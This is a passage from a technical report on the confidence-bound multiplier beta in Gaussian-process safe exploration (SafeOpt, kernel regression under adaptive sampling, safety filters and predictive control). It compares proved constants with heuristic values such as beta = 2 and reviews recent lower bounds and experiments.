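Now suppose that the ten runs are at ten different gains, each at least three length scales from the next, so that the results are nearly unrelated. A 99% interval for normal noise at one tested gain still needs a noise factor of about 2.6. Covering all ten tested gains at once, after the last run, needs about 3.3. The proof covers all ten by bounding N_t, which here is nearly the length of the vector of ten noise terms. A 99% limit on that length needs a factor of 4.8, and the theorem uses 7.4.

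The increase from 3.3 to 4.8 comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step that separates the noise from the gain x. The resulting bound also covers combinations of the ten noise terms that the prediction doesn't use at any gain. Teutsch and colleagues instead bound the noise error directly at each point of a fine grid, divide δ among the points, and add a margin for the space between them.

The rest of the factor, from 4.8 to 7.4, covers non-normal noise, all rounds at once, and gains that depend on earlier results. It also includes any looseness left in the mixture argument. Covering all rounds matters even at a single gain, because with normal noise and unlimited runs, an engineer who checked a 99% interval after every run would be certain to see it fail eventually. The theorem covers all rounds efficiently. In the repeated-measurement example it needs a factor of 4.01, while the simpler method of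 giving round t a share of δ proportional to 1/t² needs 4.56 at round ten for sub-Gaussian noise.

Adaptive sampling can bias an average even when every noise term has mean zero. Suppose the engineer correctly expects f(0) = 1 and repeats the run only if the first result is below 1. The first noise term then has weight 1 in the average when it is positive and ½ when it is negative. With R = 0.1 and normal noise, the average overestimates performance by 0.02 in expectation, which is the dangerous direction. The self-normalised inequality allows for adaptive sampling. The grid-based bound of Teutsch and colleagues treats the inputs as fixed in advance, so its smaller noise term comes with a weaker guarantee.

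A weaker promise doesn't always give a narrower interval, though. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues also proved a bound for inputs fixed beforehand and independent noise. It multiplies R‖h(x)‖ by

√(t + 2√(t log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ)),

which is 5.73 for ten runs. At x = 1, this gives a noise allowance of 0.110, far below the 3.193 of the adaptive bound. At x = 0, it gives 0.181, which is more than the adaptive bound's 0.127. The fixed-input proof limits the length of the whole noise vector, although only the average matters when all the runs are at one gain.

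The same paper has the clearest test of how often such a bound fails. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 random functions from a known RKHS and, for each one, drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements. With δ = 0.1, the theorem allows for 1,000 failures per function. They found none with either the squared exponential or a Matérn kernel. However, they picked the inputs at random without looking at earlier results, checked the bound only once per data set, after the fiftieth measurement, and used random functions rather than the worst ones. The extra width is there to cover inputs chosen using earlier results, repeated checks, and worst-case functions, so an engineer can't tell from this test how much of the width is unnecessary. Fiedler and colleagues also caution that the way test functions are generated can be misleading.

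### The maximum γ_t and the early constants

The width of 0.298 in the fifth row of the first table assumes a range of gains wide enough to include ten nearly unrelated ones. The largest possible log determinant is then 10 log(101) = 46.2, while the log determinant for the engineer's ten runs is 6.9. Using the maximum raises β from 6.01 to 9.44, as if the engineer had explored ten separate regions and noise had affected the estimate in each. A safety check made after the data are collected doesn't need this increase.

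The theorem of Chowdhury and Gopalan also uses γ_t, but in this example its requirement on λ widens the bound more. For a session of ten runs, it sets λ = 1.2, which is 120 times the true noise variance. The multiplier is then 2.42 rather than 6.01, but σ rises to 0.327, so the half-width is 0.79. Some of that width covers real error caused by the large λ, which puts the prediction 11% below the average result and means it can be off by 0.21 even without noise. Comparing multipliers from papers that use different values of λ can therefore be badly misleading.

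The 2009 theorem gives by far the widest interval. Its γ_11 is at least 3.50, the value for eleven runs at the same gain, and ln³(11/0.01) is 343. The squared multiplier β² is therefore at least 300 × 3.50 × 343, or about 361,000, so β is at least 600 and the half-width is at least 19. The error at x = 0, however, cannot exceed 0.102, because the theorem allows no noise term larger than 0.1. The engineer would need more than 15,000 runs at the same gain before the interval became narrower than ±2, the range the norm bound guarantees without any runs.

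Srinivas and colleagues say they did not optimise their constants. In their synthetic experiments, they used the formula from their theorem for functions drawn from the GP, which has no factor of 300. Its multiplier rises from 4.4 in the first round to 6.9 in the thousandth. They still divided the square of the multiplier by five, a factor chosen by cross-validation, which lowered the multiplier to between 2.0 and 3.1. But they were tuning for a fast search, and a multiplier that speeds up the search for the maximum may give bounds that don't contain the function everywhere.

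### Widths that ignore the results

When the kernel and λ are fixed, σ_t and the determinant depend only on which gains were tested, so the results of the ten runs did not directly affect any of the widths so far. Results can affect the width indirectly, by changing which gain is tested next, but two machines tested at the same gains get intervals of the same width, however differently they behave.

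The measured values can tighten the error bound considerably. If a single noiseless measurement gives f(0) = 1.5, then f is 1.5k(·, 0) plus a function orthogonal to k(·, 0), and the squared norms of the two parts add up to ‖f‖². With B = 2, the second part has norm at most √(4 − 2.25) = 1.32. At x = 1, where σ is 0.795, the error is therefore at most 1.05, while the standard formula gives Bσ = 1.59. If the measurement had been exactly 2, the second part would have to be zero and the engineer would know f at every gain. The formula would still give 1.59, which is the largest possible error only if the measurement was zero.

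The opposite case, where B is too small, is more worrying. Suppose exact measurements at x = 0 and x = 0.1 give 1 and −1. The smoothest function in the RKHS through both points has norm 20, so the assumption B = 2 is false. If both measurements were 1, a norm of 1.0 would be enough. The intervals have the same width in both cases and are very narrow between the two gains. An engineer can compute the smallest norm that fits the data and compare it with B, but the standard bound does not include this check.

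One theorem does give a width that depends on the measured values. For a kernel that is slightly wrong, Fiedler and colleagues add a term proportional to the norm of the vector of those values. The term grows when the values are large or numerous, whether or not the model predicted them. Many implementations also re-estimate the length scale as data arrive, so a surprising result can change σ_t at every gain. But the theorems assume a kernel given in advance and, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, do not directly apply to one fitted to the same data.

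## Could a better proof stop the bounds growing with the data?

The multiplier in the standard bounds contains the square root of the log determinant, or of its maximum γ_t, and both grow as the machine collects data. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, asked whether this growth is unavoidable or results from a weakness in the proof. They suspected the latter, because the growth nearly disappears when the engineer fixes all the inputs in advance.

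With fixed inputs, the weights h_i(x) are fixed too, so the noise error at a gain x is a sum of independent terms. Its spread is at most R‖h(x)‖, which is never more than (R/√λ)σ_t(x). A bound at one gain therefore needs only

β = B + (R/√λ)√(2 log(2/δ)),

which does not depend on t at all. Covering every gain with a grid, which has to get finer as t grows, adds a term of order d log t under the root, where d is the number of adjustable gains. Under adaptive sampling, the best known bound had γ_t in that place. Vakili and colleagues expected that someone could replace it with roughly d log t.

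They were mainly interested in how fast a search finds the maximum. GP-UCB always tries the gain with the highest upper bound. Its total loss over t rounds is at most about β_t√(tγ_t), or γ_t√t with the standard β_t. If γ_t grows faster than √t, this limit grows faster than t and guarantees nothing. In safe exploration, β_t also determines which gains the machine may try.

### Why safe exploration is adaptive

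The fixed-input bound can be used when the choice of where to measure doesn't depend on earlier results. Always picking the gain with the largest σ_t meets this condition if the machine may try any gain, because σ_t doesn't depend on the results. It doesn't meet the condition in safe exploration, where the choice is limited to the safe set, which depends on μ_t and therefore on past noise.

In the earlier example of a single trial at x = 0, with a true value of 2 and a multiplier of 4, SafeOpt's direct rule certifies gains up to 0.42 if the noise in that trial is −0.2, and up to 0.50 if it is +0.2. The largest σ in the safe set is at its edge, so the noise in the first trial determines where the second one happens.

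When the GP learns how a machine moves, sampling is adaptive even if the controller ignores the data, because the inputs are the states the machine passes through and each state is affected by the random disturbance from the step before.

### How fast γ_t grows

Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, settled the growth rates for the two common kernel families, up to constant factors:

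- For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, γ_t grows as (t/λ)^(d/(2ν+d)).
- For the squared exponential kernel with λ fixed, γ_t grows as (log t)^(d+1)/(log log t)^d.

The Matérn exponent comes from balancing two terms in a bound. A grid with about M points along each axis has about M^d points in total, so the values on the grid account for about M^d directions of function space. A function of norm 1 that is zero on the grid can reach only about M^(−ν) elsewhere. The number of directions that t noisy measurements can resolve is therefore at most about M^d + (t/λ)M^(−2ν). The two terms are equal when M = (t/λ)^(1/(2ν+d)), which gives the stated rate.

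The exponent matters because the confidence width, β_t σ_t, shrinks only if σ_t falls faster than β_t grows. An identity from Srinivas and colleagues implies that the typical σ_t at the tested gains falls roughly as √(γ_t/t). If β_t grows as √γ_t, the width scales as about γ_t/√t. For a Matérn kernel, this shrinks only if ν is larger than d/2, so with ν = 3/2 it fails to shrink once the engineer tunes three or more gains at once.

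The roughest common Matérn kernel has ν = 1/2, so even a single gain is a borderline case. Suppose the engineer spreads t runs evenly over a range ten length scales wide, with B = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The table gives β_t and the half-width in the middle of the range. The adaptive columns use the actual determinant, and the fixed-input columns divide δ equally among 10,000 candidate gains and all t rounds.

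| Runs | β_t, adaptive | Half-width | β_t, fixed inputs | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.6 | 1.88 | 8.2 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 68.6 | 3.21 | 8.9 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 213.5 | 3.19 | 9.5 | 0.14 |

The adaptive interval widens from the first row to the second, then settles near 3.2 however long the engineer continues. The norm bound alone limits f to ±2. If the proof caused this, a better one would be very valuable.

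### Steering an estimate with past noise

*A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (Lattimore, 2023) gave the first strong evidence against the conjecture. The proof works in continuous time, where measurements arrive as an unbroken stream, so that the calculations can be exact.

Each input has two parts, a and b. The schedule for b is fixed in advance, and only a depends on the data. A coin toss decides whether the response is zero everywhere or the sum of a and an unknown function of b. At each moment, the sampling rule estimates the unknown function as if the second case were true and sets a to minus the estimate. The predicted response in the second case is then zero, the same as in the first.

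Lattimore proves that the slope on a is always equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the data, so no estimate has a lower average squared error than ½. The model's standard deviation for the slope still keeps falling, because a keeps varying. For a kernel of this type, the GP mean's average squared error, in units of σ_t², grows as fast as γ_t up to logarithmic factors.

Lattimore also ran a small discrete-time simulation. The true response is zero, b never changes, and the model fits only a constant and a slope on a. The rule lowers a slightly after every positive noise term and raises it after every negative one, in steps that shrink over time. A positive noise term therefore tends to occur at a higher a than the runs that follow it, which looks like a real upward slope in the data. Across 1,000 repetitions of 100,000 rounds each, the estimated slopes cluster around 1, although the true slope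 is 0. Under Lattimore's continuous-time formula, the typical error is at least three of the model's own standard deviations.

### The discrete-time answer

Lattimore's theorem left two gaps besides continuous time. It concerns a slope, which is not the value of the function at any single input, and its range of inputs expands as the data accumulate. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, closed both in November 2026 and answered the question in its original form, for the worst kernel. Their kernel is

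k((a, b), (a′, b′)) = aa′ + Σ_l α_l cos(l(b − b′)),

where a lies between −1 and 1, b is an angle, and the weights α_l are proportional to l^(−2s) and add up to 1. The first term is a linear kernel. The second is a periodic Sobolev kernel, whose functions are smoother when s is larger. For this sum, γ_t grows as (t/λ)^(1/(2s)), the same rate as for a one-dimensional Matérn kernel with ν = s − ½.

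The true function is f(a, b) = −Ba, which has norm exactly B and doesn't depend on b. The noise is normal with standard deviation R. The sampling rule works as follows:

1. It fixes the angles in advance, going through about t/20 equally spaced angles in the same order twenty times.
2. After each round it computes y + Ba, which is exactly that round's noise term.
3. It sets the next a to minus a weighted sum of all earlier noise terms. The weights reflect how strongly the periodic kernel relates each earlier angle to the present one, and a scale factor keeps the movements small.

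A positive noise term in an early pass thus lowers a when the rule returns to nearby angles. The false slope from Lattimore's simulation now arises separately in each component of the angle's effect that the data can resolve, and the number of such components grows at the same rate as γ_t. These components all bias the same slope on a in the same direction. The main part of the error is a sum of squares, so its terms cannot cancel.

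Hu and Simchi-Levi evaluate the interval at a = 1, b = 0, which they choose before seeing any data. The model's standard deviation there stays above 0.3, while the prediction error grows like (R/√λ)√γ_t. The prediction also overestimates f, which is the dangerous kind of error.

The proof needs five random quantities to stay within their usual ranges and allows each a 1/11 chance of failing, so for large enough t the error is this large with probability at least 6/11. Any smaller multiplier would miss in more than half of all repetitions, and so could not be valid for any δ up to ½. For large t and δ up to ¼, the smallest valid multiplier in this report's notation is therefore

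β_t ≍ B + (R/√λ)√(γ_t + log(1/δ)),

where ≍ means equal up to constant factors that depend only on s. The upper half of this result is the standard bound. No better proof can remove √γ_t from a bound that has to hold for every kernel and every sampling rule.

### What the lower bound leaves open

The constant factors are large. The noise term in the lower bound is at least 97 times smaller than the one in the upper bound. The theorem applies only once t is large. With s = 1 and λ = 0.01, the proof's estimates require about ten billion runs. The result is about growth and doesn't establish how large β must be in a session of fifty runs. Lattimore's simulations are more informative at that scale. In one, with a 50-feature version of a similar kernel, the estimate was already settling away from the truth after 1,000 rounds.

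The example also depends on the linear term, because the sampling rule works by biasing the slope on a. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether a Matérn or squared exponential kernel alone would behave the same way. The answer matters more for Matérn kernels, because with the squared exponential kernel γ_t grows only as a power of log t, so even a proof that stopped the bounds growing would tighten them only slightly.

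The theorem also covers only intervals of the form μ_t ± β_tσ_t. In the hard example, the norm bound alone keeps f between −1.41B and 1.41B at the chosen input, while the GP's prediction can eventually leave that range. Cutting off every interval at those limits would give a valid interval whose width stopped growing. Hu and Simchi-Levi list a lower bound for all possible intervals as an open problem.

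Finally, the sampling rule uses the true function to work out the noise, then uses the noise to make the model's predictions wrong, and SafeOpt does neither. The lower bound therefore doesn't rule out that a proof about SafeOpt's own way of choosing gains might justify a smaller multiplier. Computing the width from the data doesn't help in the hard example, where any valid width must still be this large in at least a fraction 6/11 − δ of repetitions.

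### Keeping the noise away from the choices

Search algorithms can avoid the wider bounds by changing how they collect data. In batched elimination, the algorithm picks a batch of gains before seeing any of their results, usually by choosing the gain with the largest σ each time. It then fits a GP to that batch alone, computes fixed-input intervals, and discards every gain whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound. It picks the next batch from the gains that remain. Vakili and colleagues point out that the narrower bound is valid within a batch only if the GP leaves out data from earlier batches, because the noise in that data influenced which gains were picked.

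*Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (2026) uses this design and also requires the noise terms in a batch to be independent of each other given the chosen inputs. The adaptive theorems do not require this.

Batching loses very little in theory. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, prove that, for essentially any kernel, no algorithm can have a worst-case total loss much below √(Tγ_T) after T rounds. Batched elimination matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, using a number of batches that grows only as log log T. But Lattimore remarks that techniques for creating independence generally make algorithms perform worse in practice, and Iwazaki (2025), in *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly-Optimal Regret*, notes that with noise-free measurements GP-UCB tends to beat near-optimal algorithms that choose their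 inputs without looking at the results.

Data thinning lets the engineer keep the old data. Suppose the noise is normal with a known standard deviation R. For each result y, the engineer draws a random number ω from the same distribution and forms y + ω and y − ω. Their noise terms are uncorrelated and jointly normal, so they are independent, and each has variance 2R². The engineer can use the first series to choose inputs and the second to build fixed-input intervals. Hu and Simchi-Levi report that Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026) combine thinning with phased elimination and get near-optimal total loss. *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (2026) similarly splits an existing data set into independent parts, one for each phase. To use thinning, the engineer must know the exact noise distribution, not just an upper limit on R.

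### Is there room for this under a safety constraint?

These search methods assume that the machine may try any gain, but batching also works under a safety constraint. The engineer can keep the safe set fixed during a batch, choose gains inside it without looking at the new results, and enlarge it only when the batch is finished. Given the earlier batches, the chosen gains are fixed, so the narrower bound applies. If the failure probabilities of all the batches add up to at most δ, every run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Gains certified earlier stay certified, so the engineer can use each new batch mainly to test gains near the edge of the safe set.

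The drawback is that the safe set expands more slowly. SafeOpt can enlarge it after every run, while the batched version has to wait until a batch ends and then start with an empty GP. Eliminating gains also becomes risky, because testing a gain that performs poorly may be the only safe way to reach a better one.

Batching may not tighten the bounds in a short session. With δ = 0.01 divided among 10,000 candidate gains and 20 batches, the fixed-input noise factor is 5.9. The adaptive bound's factor was 4.0 for the ten repeated runs in the earlier example and 7.4 for ten widely separated gains. Batching therefore gives tighter bounds only once the runs have covered several separate regions.

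The simple form of thinning fails here because the intervals from the second series decide where the machine may go next, so the noise in that series affects the inputs and is no longer independent of them. The engineer would need a fresh part of the data for each enlargement of the safe set. Splitting a result into m independent parts gives each part a noise variance of mR².

For learned dynamics, batching doesn't solve the problem. A controller can keep its model fixed during a batch, but each disturbance still changes the next state, so the inputs within one trajectory depend on earlier noise. To get fixed inputs, the engineer would have to return the machine to a state chosen in advance before every measurement.

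## What happens when the proved constant is replaced by a fixed number?

In the earlier example of repeated runs at one gain, suppose that the true performance is 0.15 above the safety threshold and that the measurements average to the true value. The gain counts as safe once βσ falls below 0.15, because the lower bound is then above the threshold. This takes 17 runs with the thesis's β, which is about 6 here, and two runs with β = 2. If the margin is only 0.05, it takes 162 runs and 16 runs, respectively. Because σ shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the number needed grows roughly with the square of β, so an engineer who sets β to 2 needs about 90% fewer runs.

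### When exploration stops

More runs don't always make up for a larger β. SafeOpt searches a finite list of candidates. Suppose the candidate gains are 0.3 length scales apart and the initial safe set contains only x = 0. The results there average 1.5, and the threshold is h = 0. At x = 0.3, the prediction is about 1.43. Repeating the run at x = 0 can't bring the standard deviation at x = 0.3 below 0.29, because repetition removes the noise but gives no information about the slope.

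With β = 2, SafeOpt's direct rule certifies the next two gains on either side after one run, but with the proved β, the lower bound at x = 0.3 never rises above −0.3 and the search never leaves its starting point.

In a 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues measured how often SafeOpt failed to get started. They generated 100 random functions with RKHS norm 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run. Every run started in the same safe interval as the function's maximum, so a safe path to the maximum always existed. With β = 2, 1.93% of the runs failed to get started. With the proved β, 30.40% failed when the true norm was used, and 68.34% failed when the norm bound was 20, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.

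By the end, the searches had climbed an average of 88.75% of the way from the threshold to the maximum with β = 2, 82.45% with the proved β, and 76.69% with the doubled norm bound. The average loss looks modest, but an engineer with one machine faces a nearly one-in-three chance that the search makes no progress.

### When a controller finds no feasible plan

In predictive control the width enters at every step of the plan. Let e_j be the largest possible distance between the planned and the actual state after j steps. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most some factor L, and the model adds an error of at most βσ. The actual state may also be less familiar to the model than the planned one. If σ rises by at most s for each unit of distance from the plan, then

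e_{j+1} ≤ (L + βs) e_j + βσ.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* derives a bound of this form, in which β increases both the error that each step adds and the factor that multiplies earlier errors. Suppose L = 0.9, so that feedback removes a tenth of any error per step, with σ = 0.005 m and s = 0.03. Over 31 steps, the horizon in that paper's experiments, tripling β from 2 to 6 raises the possible error about twentyfold, from 0.18 m to 3.7 m. A drone with a metre of room on each side has plenty of feasible plans at β = 2 but none at β = 6.

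Most machines also have several state variables, each with its own GP. To cover all n of them at once, the paper divides δ by n, so log(1/δ) becomes log(n/δ) in the formula. With six outputs, β in the repeated-run example would rise only from 6.01 to 6.44. Conservatism increases more when a constraint depends on several outputs, because the planner has to allow for all their errors together.

Safety filters have the same difficulty. A safety filter changes an ordinary controller's command as little as possible to keep the system safe. The filter in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses a control barrier function, a known function that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter accepts a command only if, under any dynamics inside the GP bound, the barrier function falls no faster than a set limit, which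 becomes stricter near the boundary. To account for the worst case, it subtracts a margin proportional to β times the square root of the summed variances of all outputs, so six equally uncertain outputs give a margin about 2.4 times that of one. If the margin is too large, every command fails the test and the filter has no command to return.

When no command passes the safety filter, most methods assume that a safe backup controller exists. Capone and colleagues instead apply the command with the highest upper bound, measure the result, and update the model until some command passes again. In a simulated cruise control that started without a model of the car, the filter often had no feasible command during the first 6 seconds of a 100-second run. In a simulated quadrotor, the problem lasted about 2 of 50 seconds.

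The guarantee holds only if the controller can collect enough data before the system could reach the boundary. The number of measurements the theorem requires grows with β² times the information gain, so tripling β means sampling about nine times as fast. The plotted simulations take a measurement every hundred-thousandth of a second. At lower sampling rates, some of the 100 simulations failed.

### Which constants do people use?

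Fiedler and colleagues report that β was set to 2 in Berkenkamp and colleagues' quadrotor experiments and in Turchetta and colleagues (2016), to 3 in Helwa and colleagues (2019) and Baumann and colleagues (2021), and to 4 in Sukhija and colleagues (2022). They knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants before their own that used a proved value. Sui and colleagues didn't report the exact settings of the original SafeOpt experiments, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from the description that those experiments also used a heuristic value.

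In 2025, Fiedler and colleagues suggested a likely reason: the 2009 theorem has enormous constants, and the 2017 theorem contains γ_t, which is hard to evaluate. The thesis's formula has neither problem.

Under the Bayesian reading, the constants 2, 3 and 4 correspond to probabilities from the normal distribution. The table gives the probability that the lower bound, the side that matters for safety, holds at one input and at 20 unrelated inputs that the engineer chose in advance.

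| β | One input | All 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 63% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.997% | 99.94% |

So even someone who believes the function was drawn from the prior should hesitate to use a constant of 2 for a search that visits many regions. None of these percentages applies to a fixed function.

### Theorem and experiment in recent papers

In some recent work, the controller samples several functions from the GP and accepts a plan only if it is safe for every one of them. This method replaces the fixed β without using the proved one.

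*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* states its safety theorem with the thesis's β. Its experiments use 50 sampled functions for a pendulum and 15 for a simulated drone and racing car, and the text gives no value of β for them. The theory behind the sampling also requires tightening the constraints by an amount that depends on the number of samples. The experiments omit this tightening, and the number of samples was a setting to calibrate until the plans satisfied the constraints. The drone and the car did not violate the constraints.

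At any one state, the samples cover roughly as much as a tube with β = 2, since the highest of 15 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 50 lies 2.2 above it. Along a whole plan, the samples are less cautious than that tube, because the tube allows for the worst error at every step, while each sample is a single function whose errors vary from place to place.

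Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an explicit formula for how many samples would be enough. Their algorithm learns over repeated episodes and must keep the expected total cost of each episode below a limit, which is a weaker requirement than safety at every step. The theorem has two parts. With enough draws from the prior, at least one is probably within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. If a policy then satisfies the cost limit on all the draws, with a margin proportional to ζ, it also satisfies the limit on the real system. The number of draws M has to satisfy

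M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where n is the number of state variables and exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a draw from the zero-mean prior stays within ±ζ everywhere.

The norm bound B appears inside an exponential, so the required number of draws, M, grows extremely fast with B. For two state variables, δ = 0.01 and φ = 0, which is far too generous, the formula requires 250 draws for B = 2 and 41 million for B = 4. The GP experiments use 30, which would satisfy the formula only for B below 1.4. Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples kept their policies safe in practice.

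The experiments also differ from the theorem in other ways. The main ones draw each transition separately instead of drawing whole functions, a shortcut the theorem doesn't cover. Vignola and colleagues also chose the safety margin by observation. They compared three sampling methods on two simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. The shortcut and the method closest to the theorem had no violations. The third method, which redraws the functions after every episode, had a small average violation on one task. The published mean and standard deviation are consistent with only one of the five seeds failing.

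Five seeds are weak evidence of safety, because a method that breaks the constraint in a quarter of all sessions still has a 24% chance of completing five without a violation. Vignola and colleagues' comparison with no allowance for uncertainty is more informative. When they enforced the limit only on the GP's mean prediction (β = 0), the policies broke it on both tasks. They also tested a remote-controlled car, but with an ensemble of neural networks, which they call a heuristic that the GP theorems don't cover.

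Capone and colleagues' theorem uses a β of the Chowdhury and Gopalan type, with γ_t and with δ divided among the outputs. Their main text gives neither the β nor the norm bounds used in the simulations. The theorem's printed formula also multiplies the square root by the noise level R instead of R/√λ, although their GP uses λ = R². Fiedler and colleagues' 2021 theorem has the same slip. In the one-trial example used earlier to illustrate it, this formula's interval would miss the true value in about 18% of repetitions.

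Real-β-SafeOpt, the version of SafeOpt that Fiedler and colleagues ran with a proved β, is the clear exception to the pattern. They also cite their own 2021 paper on robust control as an example of a method that can use such bounds.

### The norm bound hidden in a constant

An engineer who fixes β without choosing B still needs to limit the norm for the theorem to apply. The theorem's β is B, the bound on the norm, plus an allowance for noise, so β = 2 requires B to be less than 2. In the example of ten repeated runs, the noise allowance alone is 4.01, so the theorem can't justify β = 2 for any B.

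Noise isn't essential to the problem. Suppose that a single exact measurement gives f(0) = 1.5, with h = 0 and ℓ = 1. With β = 2, the direct rule certifies gains up to x = 0.67, where the prediction is 1.2 and σ is 0.6. Among the functions that have norm at most B and agree with the measurement, the lowest possible value at that gain is

1.2 − 0.6 √(B² − 1.5²).

For B = 2 this is 0.41, so the gain is safe. For B = 2.5 it is exactly zero, and for B = 4 it is −1.02. Here β = 2 is safe for every function with norm up to 2.5, but at any larger norm it is unsafe for some functions. An engineer who picks the constant out of habit assumes a limit on the norm without stating it, so nothing prompts them to check whether that limit is plausible for this machine.

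### How often does β = 2 fail?

Before testing the algorithm, Fiedler and colleagues checked whether μ ± 2σ contained the function everywhere, again using 100 random functions with norm 10. The functions were defined on the range from −2 to 2, with a squared exponential kernel of length scale 0.14. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements, with normal noise of variance 0.01, and fitted a GP with the correct kernel. On average across the functions, the bound failed somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

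If every data set had the same 27% chance of failure, the standard deviation of the failure counts across functions would be only about 45. The largest standard deviation possible with this mean is 4,453, which would occur if the bound always failed for some functions and never failed for the others. The actual standard deviation, which is larger than the mean, is close to that maximum, so the bound must hold nearly always for most functions and fail nearly always for a minority.

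The design of the test suggests why. According to the paper, the measurements all lie between 0 and 1, but the check covers the range from −2 to 2. More than a few length scales from the data, the prediction is practically zero and the interval is ±2. A function with norm 10 can reach values up to 10, and if it rises above 2 there, the bound fails whatever the noise. Failure then depends mostly on the function, so repeating the experiment with the same function will usually give the same result.

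A bound can fail at inputs that SafeOpt never tries, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran the algorithm. They set the safety threshold a fifth of a standard deviation below each function's average value and gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope. On their main example function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 tried at least one unsafe input, while none did with the proved β, computed using the true norm and δ = 0.01.

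That function was the worst of the 100, with an unsafe trial in 28.62% of runs at β = 2. The average over all 100 was 3.95%. This average better predicts what a typical user would experience if real machines resembled these functions, but a guarantee for the particular machine being tuned must also cover the worst function. With the proved β, none of the million runs across all the functions included an unsafe trial.

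The Lipschitz constant probably explains why unsafe trials were so much rarer than failures of the bound. Under SafeOpt's original rule, an unsafe input can enter the safe set only if the lower bound is too high at an input already in the set, so errors in distant, unmeasured regions do no harm. The direct rule, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used with β = 2 on their quadrotor, lacks this protection. Fiedler and colleagues did not test that rule, so the 3.95% may understate its risk.

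The result also depends on the norm of the test functions. For its main comparison, the paper gives noise of at most 0.01 and a nominal noise variance of 0.01. The proved β then stays between 10 and about 11 for all 20 trials. The norm accounts for 10 of that, as an allowance for unexplored parts of the function. Setting β = 2 removes four-fifths of this allowance, which makes up almost all of the reduction in β. For functions with a norm near 2, the same constant would do much less damage, but it would also narrow the bounds less. Fiedler and colleagues did find in their 2021 experiments that the computable bound was often not much wider than the common heuristics.

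The tests also don't identify the smallest safe constant. The theorem allows up to 100 failures in 10,000 runs at δ = 0.01, and there were none, so a value between 2 and 10 might have been safe enough for all 100 functions. An engineer couldn't have known which value without trying it on those functions. The theorem's formula for β also leads to violations when the norm bound used in it is too small.

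### When is a fixed constant defensible?

The usual defence of a fixed β is that it works in practice. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a chosen β can be a useful heuristic, and they cite successes reported by Berkenkamp, Baumann, Sukhija and their colleagues. Those experiments used real machines, and a method that let them crash very often would not have become popular.

But success on hardware is weak evidence about rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of sessions fail, an engineer needs 299 sessions in a row without a failure. The sessions also have to cover a suitable variety of machines. If failure depends mostly on the function, as the spread in the test suggests, an engineer who runs hundreds of good sessions on one quadrotor learns a lot about it but little about other quadrotors.

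Another defence is that engineers tune β by trial, as they tune everything else, raising it until the violations stop. Fiedler and colleagues reply that the trials are then part of the method, which makes it a different algorithm from SafeOpt, with its unsafe runs occurring during tuning. They decline to compare its performance with that of Real-β-SafeOpt because the two solve different problems. Tuning by trial is reasonable in a simulator or on a cheap copy of the machine. The tuned constant then carries over if the real performance function is no rougher, relative to the chosen length scale, than the ones used for tuning. This is again an assumption about the norm, although an engineer with a good simulator may have some grounds for it.

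A fixed constant is easiest to justify when a few failures are acceptable, as with the robot that can fall over and keep learning. Avoiding every fall would be a mistake there, because bolder exploration finds better policies. Fiedler and colleagues mention several methods built for such problems, including crash-aware Bayesian optimization, which treats a crash as an unsuccessful experiment, and conservative bandit algorithms, which explore carefully from a default strategy. SafeOpt with β = 2 can be grouped with these methods as a cautious search method without a guarantee.

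In their averaged results, β = 2 covered 6.3 percentage points more of the distance between the threshold and the maximum than the proved β did, but 3.95% of its runs included an unsafe trial. By a rough calculation, the fixed constant is the better choice if the harm from a run with an unsafe trial is less than about 1.6 times the value of the whole improvement from the threshold to the maximum. That is probably true of a fall onto a padded floor, but not of a wrecked plant or an injured patient. In those settings the engineer also can't tune β by trial, because the first violation is already the accident that the method was supposed to prevent.

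## What does it mean to assume the unknown dynamics lie in a known function space?

An engineer who replaces β = 2 with the proved β regains the theorem's guarantee, provided the unknown function f meets the theorem's conditions. Vignola and colleagues write these conditions as one assumption containing three claims: the engineer knows the right kernel k, f lies in that kernel's RKHS, and f's norm in that space is at most a known number B. In their setting, f is the gap between the true dynamics and a known prior model, and the claims must hold for every component of f.

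The norm bound B has meaning only for a specified kernel. Quadrupling every kernel value halves every norm, and changing the length scale changes the norms of different functions by different factors. The assumption that f lies in the kernel's function space is false if f has no finite norm, for example because it jumps. Even if the norm is finite, it can exceed B, for example when f has a dip much narrower than the length scale.

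### What δ leaves out

The failure probability δ does not include the chance that one of the three claims is false, because only the noise is random in a frequentist bound. "Safe with probability 99%" therefore means that if all three claims are true, at most 1% of noise sequences lead to a violation. If any claim is false, the theorem does not bound the failure rate, which could be as high as 100% for that machine.

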